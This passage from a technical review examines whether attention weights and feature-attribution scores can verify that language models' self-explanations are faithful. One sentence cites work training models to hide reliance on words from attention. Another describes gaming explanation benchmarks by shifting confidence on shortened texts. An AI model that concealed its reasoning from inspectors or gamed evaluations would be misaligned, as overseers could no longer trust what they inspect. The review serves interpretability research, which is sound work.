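Once each token has a score, a program adds up the token scores within each word and compares the k highest-scoring words with the rationale. Agreement means that the model named the words it drew information from, but not that it used them in the way its explanation implies. Huang and Chan give the example of a negative movie review containing the phrase "very little positive". Most of the methods they compared tended to pick out isolated words such as "positive" and could miss the phrase that reversed its meaning. A rationale naming only "positive" could agree with such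 a list without explaining why the model answered "negative".

### Agreement with other measures of importance

The dispute began when Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two premises in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They mainly studied recurrent networks, which were common before transformers replaced them. Their networks read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, which could contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then combined these vectors, and a final layer turned the result into a prediction.

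To test the first premise, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much leaving the word out changed the prediction. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives average values, with ranges where the two labels differed. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

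| Task | Recurrent: attention and gradients | Recurrent: attention and leaving words out | Word-by-word: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and ranking them in an arbitrary order can lower tau. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but argue that it should equally lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On average, tau between those two measures was over 0.2 higher than tau between either one and attention. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the truth, so the result shows that attention measures something different but doesn't prove that attention is wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter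 (2019), who criticized the rest of the paper in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found this part convincing.

### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept a trained network's word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often small even when one word had most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the network output 0.01 both times.

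Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two sets of attention weights, from 0 for identical sets to 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to that maximum. The main exception was hospital notes that the network had classed as showing diabetes. A few words strongly indicate that diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

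Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the network would never have produced these weights. Its attention layer was trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had replaced that layer's output separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a two-label classifier reduces them to a single number, so unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may offer an explanation without being the only possible one.

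They proposed several tests of their own. One checked whether the network needed attention at all, by forcing it to weight every word equally. On a news classification task, the F1 score for the positive label barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, while on diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the two news datasets, arguing that attention can't explain predictions that don't depend on it. Another test retrained the same network from eight random starting points. On the diabetes task, the weights for negative cases already varied a good deal between runs, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

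They then trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions using different attention. For each text, training minimized

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights),

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. The imitation worked. On IMDB, the second network reached an F1 of 0.906 with an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights. Such alternatives therefore exist even when one network has to produce them for every text, though they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one true account of a prediction.

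Their best evidence for attention comes from using the weights in a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. The table shows the classifier's F1 with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
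| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than any others on three of the four tasks, and the imitating network's weights usually hurt performance. Trained attention is clearly not arbitrary, but the result is weak evidence of faithfulness, because weights can help another classifier just by marking words that are informative about the label. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the result as a measure of importance that doesn't depend on the model, whereas a faithful explanation has to describe a particular model.

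Later work found limits to both sides' results. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the imitation method failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and inference tasks. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), networks that also learned to fill in masked words were harder to imitate with different attention. The task and the training therefore both affect how freely the weights can vary.

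### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not whether those vectors still correspond to the original words. To test this, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran only the final part of the network.

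Erasing the largest attention weight nearly always affected the output more than erasing a random one, but the effect was usually too small to change the predicted label. In recurrent networks that apply attention to whole sentences, neither erasure changed the label in 84–90% of test cases, depending on the dataset. Redundancy may partly explain this, since several sentences in a question about sports can each reveal the topic.

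Serrano and Smith then erased attention weights one at a time, in ranked order, until the label changed. A better ranking should change the label with fewer erasures. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by gradients, which here measured how the decision responded to a small change in each attention weight. In every network with an encoder, a component that mixes information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Attention still usually beat a random order. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

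Their comparison of encoders matters more for later models. With a recurrent encoder, the predicted label often stayed the same until most of the attention weights had been removed. It changed sooner when the encoder mixed only neighboring words, and much sooner with no encoder. In that last case, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better.

### The case for attribution methods

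In their position paper *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that researchers were using attention for a purpose that other tools already serve. Most of the studies aimed to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually to inform a developer. Feature-attribution methods measure this directly, because they typically follow the whole computation from the input words to the output. Attention weights describe only one point in that computation, where the vectors may already mix information from several words. Attention takes less compute, but gradients need only one additional backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also ask why researchers who judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients don't just use the gradients.

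Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. Anyone who uses attention as a reference has to assume that nothing in training encouraged this.

The argument is persuasive for a developer who must pick one method, provided the attribution methods are reliable. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some are not. They also grant that attention may serve other purposes, and they call research into what it does inside a model fully justified.

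### What carries over to transformers

Bastings and Filippova note that the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions to recurrent encoders. The correlations they measured, and the ease with which they found alternative attention weights, can't be assumed to hold for a model with a thousand attention heads.

Attention was a poor guide to which words mattered in recurrent classifiers because each vector contained information from the whole text, and from the second layer onward, transformer vectors also mix information from different words. But the objection that a network may not need its attention is much weaker for transformers. A recurrent classifier could weight all words equally and lose little accuracy because its encoder had already combined them. A transformer has no other way to move information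 between words, so its attention as a whole must matter, even if many individual heads do not.

### Attention sinks

Decoder-only models place much of their attention weight on a token that carries almost no meaning. This *attention sink* is usually the first token, often a special marker that opens every text. Barbero and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1, the share of heads giving the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

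The sum-to-one rule helps to explain this, because a head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the preceding token is an apostrophe and otherwise gives its weight to the opening marker. The marker's value vector was the smallest in the example, so the head changed almost nothing when it attended to the marker. They argue that sinks keep deep models from blending all their vectors together. When they replaced one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further through Gemma without the marker.

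Sinks may not always be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds global information that affects the output. A model can also depend heavily on its sink. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with the marker always in the first position, removing the marker raised the prediction error (the validation loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. A removal test would therefore rank the marker as extremely important, even though it is meaningless.

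Sinks can distort a comparison with a rationale. Suppose an opening marker takes 80% of the toy model's attention and the eight words share the rest in their old proportions. The cosine similarity with the rationale {acting, superb} falls from 0.65 to 0.07. Dropping the marker and rescaling the other weights solves this case. The problem is harder to fix when the sink is an ordinary word, because "The" would then rank as the strongest evidence for a positive review. *Surgery* (2026) notes that a sink can be at any position and that its strength varies between heads. In Llama 3 8B, the sink was strong in the first head of the last layer and weak in the first head of the first layer, so the choice of layer affects how much attention goes to the sink.

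Attention scores also depend on the model's design. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that can shrink a head's output after the attention step, so a head no longer needs a sink to do nothing. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models performed slightly better. Raw attention scores are therefore not comparable between models with and without such gates.

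### Changing attention in language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, asked whether attention matters in decoder-only models. They focused on function words and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model keep track of earlier text. They added a fixed bonus to these tokens' scores before the softmax, in every layer and head. The largest bonus was 2, which multiplies a token's weight relative to unboosted tokens by about 7.4.

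Dangal and Shakya first checked that attention had shifted. Among pairs of positions five tokens apart, the average weight on function tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. They then tested whether the models used earlier text better. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant change. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though in only two runs. OPT improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances but lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, so its net change was about zero. They conclude that average attention mostly describes a computation rather than causing it, and that function words contribute through the content of their vectors.

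The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. They did not check whether attention had moved at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of improvement matters most. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define as the decline of attention with distance, so it is unclear how directly the results concern the models' predictions. Even a clean null result would show only that extra attention to function words doesn't help, not whether the words a model already attends to are the ones it uses.

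A second experiment tested whether models could retrieve an invented name from among three distractors. At a distance of 10 tokens, Llama-3.2-1B and OPT each ranked the right name first in about 36% of trials. At 80 tokens, OPT did so in 84% of trials and Llama in 58.5%. Attention fell less with distance in OPT than in Llama, so OPT's advantage at long distances seems consistent with the attention measurements, although Dangal and Shakya say the results are the opposite of what those measurements would lead one to expect. Within each model, retrieval improved as attention declined, which counts against a simple link between the two, but the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance and may also have affected retrieval.

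### Learning which heads to use

The strongest recent defense of attention depends on treating heads differently. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked the small model Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head put high weights on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Other heads put more weight on unrelated parts of the report, and the token with the highest average score across all heads seemed arbitrary.

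AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each attention head and scores a word or sentence by summing θ × attention weight over all heads. Training uses 2,000 examples and runs the model on each one 32 times, hiding a new random half of the input tokens each time, for a total of about 64,000 runs. It then adjusts the coefficients until the total score of the visible tokens predicts how likely the model is to produce its original response. After training, AT2 can score a new response in less than half the time of a single run.

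Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summarization and question answering with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested it on a reasoning model, tracing final answers to the input and to sentences in the chain of thought. They measured how much the probability of the response fell after removing the five top-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients, and did about as well as a method that runs many removals for every new response. Plain averaging worked poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, and earlier research also found it accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so they seem to capture something stable about the heads.

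These results show that attention weights can be used to predict which parts of the input a response depends on, once we know which heads to use. That makes AT2 a better reference than the last layer or a plain average. However, AT2 learns from removals and is evaluated with them, so it is not independent of removal tests. If a rationale agrees with AT2, also passing a removal test adds little evidence.

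## Feature-attribution scores as the reference

Bastings and Filippova preferred feature attribution to attention because attribution directly measures how much each input word contributed to the output. But the many attribution methods can give the same word different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of these differences to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what a method compares the input with.

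Here f is the model, x is the input, and x′ is the comparison input, or *baseline*. For text, the baseline might be an empty review or a row of blank tokens. Many methods aim for *completeness*, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The toy model gives the full review 80 points and an empty one 50, so a complete method divides 30 points among the words.

### Methods that use gradients

The gradient ∂f/∂x_i measures how fast the output changes when input i changes slightly. Three common methods use it in different ways:

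- *gradient saliency*: |∂f/∂x_i|
- *input×gradient*: x_i · ∂f/∂x_i
- *integrated gradients*: (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i along a straight line from x′ to x

A language model represents each word as an embedding with many numbers, so the gradients for those numbers have to be combined into one score. Saliency usually takes the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the answer. Input×gradient multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products, so its score can be positive or negative.

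To apply these formulas to the toy model, let each word's presence vary from 0 to 1, so that

f = 50 + 30·superb − 20·drags + 20·drags·but.

Evaluated on the full review, the gradient is 30 for "superb", 20 for "but" and −20 + 20 = 0 for "drags". Input×gradient gives the same scores because every word's presence value is 1.

A gradient describes only small changes, which is a problem when the output has leveled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so both saliency and input×gradient make the input look almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993 because it averages the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 1. Implementations approximate this average with 20 to 300 steps.

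On the path from an empty review to the toy review, all the words appear gradually and at the same rate. The gradient for "drags" rises from −20 to 0 and averages −10, while the gradient for "but" rises from 0 to 20 and averages 10. The gradient for "superb" stays at 30, and the three scores add up to 30.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output and passes its value, or relevance, back through the network one layer at a time:

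R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here z_ij is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. A unit that received 3 from one source and 1 from another sends three-quarters of its relevance to the first and one-quarter to the second. Contributions with opposite signs can make the shares very large. If a unit received 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1 and the shares are 30 and −29. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. In simple networks without bias terms, that variant gives the same scores as input×gradient, but transformers need extra rules for passing relevance back through attention.

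### Methods that remove words

*Leave-one-out*, also known as occlusion, scores a word by f(x) − f(x without word i). In the toy review, removing "superb" lowers the output by 30 points, removing "but" lowers it by 20, and removing "drags" doesn't change it. These scores match the gradient scores because the toy model's output changes in proportion to the presence of any single word.

*LIME* makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple additive formula to the results,

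g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φ_i z_i,

where z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitted coefficients φ_i are the scores. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and that weighting affects the answer. If each word is present in half of the copies and all copies count equally, "but" gets 10 points and "drags" gets −10. If the weighting amounts to keeping each word 90% of the time, they get 18 and −2.

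*Shapley values* come from a 1953 method for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Imagine building the review by adding its words in random order and recording how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over all sets of words other than word i, d is the number of words, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random ordering.

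In the toy review, "but" comes before "drags" in half of the orders. In those orders, adding "drags" subtracts 20 points and also completes the pair, which adds 20, so the net change is zero. In the other half, it only subtracts 20, so its average contribution is −10. "But" adds 20 if "drags" is already there and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. "Superb" always adds 30.

| Method | superb | but | drags | Total |
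|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input×gradient, leave-one-out | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| LIME, with each word kept 90% of the time | 30 | 18 | −2 | 46 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | 30 | 10 | −10 | 30 |

All the methods give zero to the other five words and the same score to "superb". They differ in how they assign the 20 points that "drags" and "but" contribute only when both are present. Leave-one-out gives all 20 to each word, because removing either one loses all 20, so its scores add up to 50 when there are only 30 points to divide. Shapley values give each word 10.

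Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total payoff, interchangeable players must get equal scores, a player who never changes the payoff must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two games must be the sums of the separate scores. The theorem takes v(S) as given, but researchers have to decide how to run a model on a review with words missing, so the formula is less objective in practice than the proof makes it sound.

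Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of words, which means 256 runs for 8 words and over a million for 20. *SHAP* is a family of approximations. One version, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of formula as LIME, with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values if it uses every subset. The amount of computation still matters for large models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) applies attribution to a model's explanation as well as its answer. It used LIME to scale to tens of thousands of samples, up from roughly 100 in earlier SHAP-based work.

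### What agreement with these scores tests

When a stated rationale agrees with attribution scores, the model has named words that changed its output, according to one method. In the toy example, the top two words by leave-one-out are "superb" and "but", so the rationale {acting, superb} matches one of them and its F1 is 0.5. Shapley values make the comparison harder because "but" and "drags" tie in absolute value. A model asked why it answered "positive" might reasonably leave out "drags", which counted against that answer, but a ranking by absolute value would penalize the omission.

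The comparison also assumes that the baseline is the right one. If the baseline is a review that already contains "drags", integrated gradients gives 20 points to "but" and none to "drags", although neither the model nor the review being explained has changed. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which two common baselines produced scores with opposite signs for most features. They don't consider this a flaw, since each baseline corresponds to a different question. But a model's explanation that it relied on "superb" doesn't specify a baseline, so the experimenter has to choose one.

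Words also depend on one another. Most SHAP implementations fill in missing features without regard to the ones that remain, which can produce inputs unlike any real text. The *conditional* version instead averages over the inputs that would normally accompany the remaining words. It stays closer to real data, but it can give credit to a word the model doesn't use. Suppose "acting" and "superb" always appeared together. Each would then be equally informative about the score, and the conditional version would give them equal credit, even though "acting" isn't in the formula. The toy model's rationale would look much better by this standard. The two versions give the same scores only when the features are independent, and researchers disagree about which to use.

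Each attribution score explains a particular output, such as a label's probability or its log-odds. Suppose removing a word lowers the log-odds of a label by 1. If the log-odds fall from 4 to 3, the probability drops from 98% to 95%, but if they fall from 1 to 0, it drops from 73% to 50%. Scores based on probabilities therefore shrink when a model is confident. For methods that average over many altered inputs, the choice between probabilities and log-odds can also change which words rank highest.

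Feature-attribution methods need a number to explain, such as a label's probability, but an essay or a piece of advice has no obvious single number. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports finding no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. Random variation in outputs is also an obstacle. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) note in *llmSHAP* that Shapley's guarantees assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models don't do this by default, so whether the guarantees hold depends on the implementation.

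### How much the methods disagree

Jain and Wallace counted low agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores as evidence against attention. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked whether attribution methods would pass the same test against one another. They trained a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets and explained 500 test examples from each. They compared the full word rankings using Kendall's tau, as Jain and Wallace had.

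| Methods compared | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients, short movie reviews | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT, short movie reviews | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, short movie reviews | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Average over methods and datasets | 0.43 | 0.11 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its value on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that its standard version closely approximates integrated gradients in simple networks, but not in networks with attention layers or connections that skip layers. Transformers have both, which may help explain the fall from 0.87 to 0.05. Even two methods that approximate Shapley values, one based on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT, had an average tau of only 0.28 across the two models.

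Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using agreement to judge attribution methods. A ranking captures only a small part of a model's behavior, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction between sentences, for example, it is unclear which should rank first. Their low tau values also reflect the order of words that hardly matter, which different methods may rank almost arbitrarily. A rationale that names only two or three words doesn't depend on that order, so tau probably overstates the problem for such rationales.

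Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, and 24 thought that the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these concerns. *Feature agreement* is the share of top-k features that two methods have in common. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if both methods put it in the same position. Two more measures also require the signs to match, and the last two compare how the methods order a chosen set of features.

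Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to a recurrent network that sorted news by topic, and compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They interpret this as disagreement on more than 90% of the top words, but the measure is extremely strict. If two methods choose the same 11 words and one moves the first word to the end, every position changes and rank agreement falls to zero. Feature agreement, which ignores order and so is more relevant to an unordered rationale, reached 0.61 between gradients and input×gradient. Two random sets of 11 words would score about 0.25.

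In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, participants either resolved disagreements between attribution methods with arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know how to resolve them. A researcher who picks SHAP as the reference for judging a language model's rationale is making much the same kind of arbitrary choice.

Attribution methods still disagree in recent work. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on conventional credit-risk models. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but their rank correlation (tau) was only 0.43, and SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. In Huang and Chan's tests on Llama-3.1-70B, no method ranked first on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

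Disagreement between attribution methods partly reflects the model, although Sarpong and Commey attribute it only to the methods' different baselines or ways of removing features. If the toy model had no interaction between "drags" and "but", all the methods in the table would agree, so their disagreement shows that the model combines the two words. Consistent with this, Neely and colleagues found that the same methods agreed far more on the simpler network than on the transformer. A word like "superb", which every method ranks highly, is therefore a much safer test of a stated rationale than a word like "drags".

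### Asking ChatGPT for word scores

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score every word in a set of movie reviews from −1 to 1, and compared these scores directly with leave-one-out and LIME scores for the same reviews. Because a different prompt can change the answer, they kept the original prompt when they reran the model with words removed from the review. LIME took an average of 183 runs per review, or about 20 minutes, whereas ChatGPT produced its own scores along with its answer, with almost no extra computation.

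Every pair of explanations disagreed strongly, but none was clearly better on removal tests, as the table shows. Comprehensiveness here is averaged over removing one word, two words and so on, and sufficiency is averaged over keeping the same numbers of words.

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Flip rate, top word removed |
|---|---|---|---|
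| **Explanation before label** | | | |
| Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| **Label before explanation** | | | |
| Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

Huang and colleagues suspected that their tests couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, so the results may not show that ChatGPT explains itself as well as LIME does. ChatGPT reported its confidence in round numbers that often stayed the same when a word was removed. Leave-one-out scores were exactly zero for 82.6% of words when the explanation came first and 54.5% when the label came first.

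One review called a movie "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". ChatGPT initially gave 0.90 as its confidence that the review was positive, and removing "ever" didn't change that figure. Removing "greatest" lowered it to 0.80, where it stayed until only "One of the, movies" was left. Removing "One" then lowered it to 0.50. By this measure "One" mattered three times as much as "greatest", but this result reflects how ChatGPT writes confidence figures more than its reasons for the classification.

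Another result confirms that the measurements had failed. Leave-one-out scores are defined as the effects of removing single words, so ranking words by score should give the same order as ranking them by effect. Instead, the correlation was about zero, because so many words tied and the program broke the ties at random.

ChatGPT's own scores had problems too. The prompt described the scale in terms of positive and negative sentiment, so the model may have rated each word's tone rather than its effect on the answer. In a favorable review of a film about "a conflicted soldier", the word "conflicted" scored −0.5 when the explanation came first and 0.8 when the label came first. When the prompt included worked examples, ChatGPT tended to copy the scores they gave for particular words, and a copied score can't measure how the model used the word in a new review.

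The study therefore shows that ChatGPT's scores differed from computed ones, but not which were more faithful. With access to the model's probabilities, researchers could avoid the rounding, but attribution methods would still disagree with each other.

### Asking models about financial data

Two studies from 2025 used tables of financial data, where each input is a named feature such as annual income. This makes attribution easier than with text, because an experimenter can replace a value with a typical one without breaking a sentence. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three open models for the probability that a borrower would repay a loan. They computed SHAP values for 250 loans and separately asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect.

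The paper examines two features in detail. According to all three models' self-explanations, a higher debt-to-income ratio would count against repayment, and SHAP values showed the same effect for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For Gemma-2-9B, SHAP values showed that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment, contradicting the model's self-explanation. For the lender's credit grade, all three models' self-explanations matched their SHAP values. The abstract states that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, but one of these six comparisons is a clear mismatch.

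The group's second study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), provides a broader count, covering four models and three tasks: predicting company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial workers' licenses. The researchers correlated each numerical feature's values with its SHAP values across 250 cases. They classed a correlation above 0.1 as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer when asked about that feature, with and without a request for a short reason.

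| Model | Agreement, direction only | Agreement, with a reason | Matching features out of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 23, then 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 21, then 21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 11, then 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 14, then 16 |

The percentages weight the three tasks equally, although the tasks have different numbers of features. Guessing among three answers would give 33%. Qwen scored below that, and only Gemma, when asked for a reason, was right about more than half of the features. When models were asked for a reason, agreement fell in four of the twelve combinations of model and task, and Llama's total didn't change, although AlMarri and colleagues call the benefit consistent. The 33% baseline is also rough, because if most features pushed in the same direction, a model could beat it by always giving that answer. AlMarri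 and colleagues themselves recommend adding a measure such as Cohen's kappa.

These figures are weaker evidence of unfaithful explanations than they appear. The researchers asked about each feature by name in a separate prompt, with no company or borrower to consider, so the model was predicting how it would use a feature in general rather than explaining an answer it had given. They also worded the question ambiguously, asking what impact the feature would have on "the classification task", where the positive class was bankruptcy. An answer of "positive" for profits could mean either that profits raise the predicted risk of bankruptcy or that they are good for the company, which would lower it.

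The SHAP values are uncertain themselves. To save computation, the researchers used only four random feature orders per case and five typical cases as the background, which still required about 1.32 million model runs. They acknowledge that other settings could change the scores. Reducing each feature to one direction also hides interactions, since a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others may look neutral.

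AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models answered from associations with words such as "cash" and "profit" rather than from how they used the numbers. They suggest testing this by replacing the names with neutral labels. An earlier study of text classification, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), found that the words models extracted as explanations correlated highly with human judgments but didn't necessarily explain the decision fully and accurately. Fayyaz and colleagues, and Brandl and Eberle, compare the same rationales with both attribution scores and human choices.

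### The circularity objection

Researchers often justify an attribution method by showing that it does well on removal tests, but leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP also compute their scores by removing words. Zhou and Shah (2022) made this objection precise in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. If a test removes the top-ranked word and counts changed labels, leave-one-out scores best by definition, because it ranks first the word whose removal matters most.

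Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to optimize because they involve removing or keeping many words, but Zhou and Shah built a method that searches for the word ranking with the best combined score. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, extends each by one word, and repeats until it has ranked the whole text. They tested it on movie reviews with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

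| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

If these scores really measure the quality of an explanation, there seems to be no good reason to use LIME when a direct search does better. Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search exploits quirks of the two scores and fails elsewhere. It did well on average on other removal measures and was competitive on tests with known answers.

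They conclude more generally that any definition of importance can be turned into a test, and vice versa. This applies to studies that use attribution as a reference. If a study grades rationales by their agreement with SHAP, SHAP itself would get a perfect score. Such a test can show that a model's explanation differs from SHAP's, but not that it is better.

High removal scores can also come from changes unrelated to the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency by changing the model's confidence on the shortened texts, while keeping its original predictions and explanations the same. Perturbation-based attribution scores depend on the same confidence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also searches for explanations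 that do well on removal scores, but treats the unfamiliar inputs as a separate problem. If an unfamiliar input produces an odd prediction, the attribution score and the removal test can both be wrong in the same way, and agreement between them won't reveal the error.

Despite this objection, perturbation scores still come from the model's behavior. When leave-one-out gives "superb" 30 points, the toy model's output falls by 30 points without the word. Human annotations have no such connection to the model. Two scores based on removal both measure the model's behavior, but they can share an error. So, as with AT2, a rationale's agreement with LIME and its success on a removal test shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

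The reply is strongest for self-explanations, because a model that names "superb" hasn't first run itself on the review without that word, so a removal test can prove it wrong. Circularity matters more when researchers compare self-explanations with LIME or leave-one-out, because those methods have an advantage on the test. In Huang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's self-explanations scored roughly as well as LIME despite this disadvantage. That would be impressive, but the rounded confidence figures didn't allow a proper comparison.

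Attribution methods can also be checked without measuring how the same model reacts to missing words. One check removes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new model, so that shortened inputs are no longer unfamiliar. This takes a great deal of computation for a large language model, and it tests what a new model can learn without those features, not what the original model used. Another check, which takes less computation, replaces the model's weights with random numbers. The attribution scores should then change substantially, since the model they describe no longer exists. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method for images, fails this check because its highlights look much the same after the replacement. Passing is only a minimum requirement, as Sarpong and Commey point out, since scores can depend on a model's weights and still be uninformative.

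## Comparing the inputs behind an answer with the inputs behind its explanation

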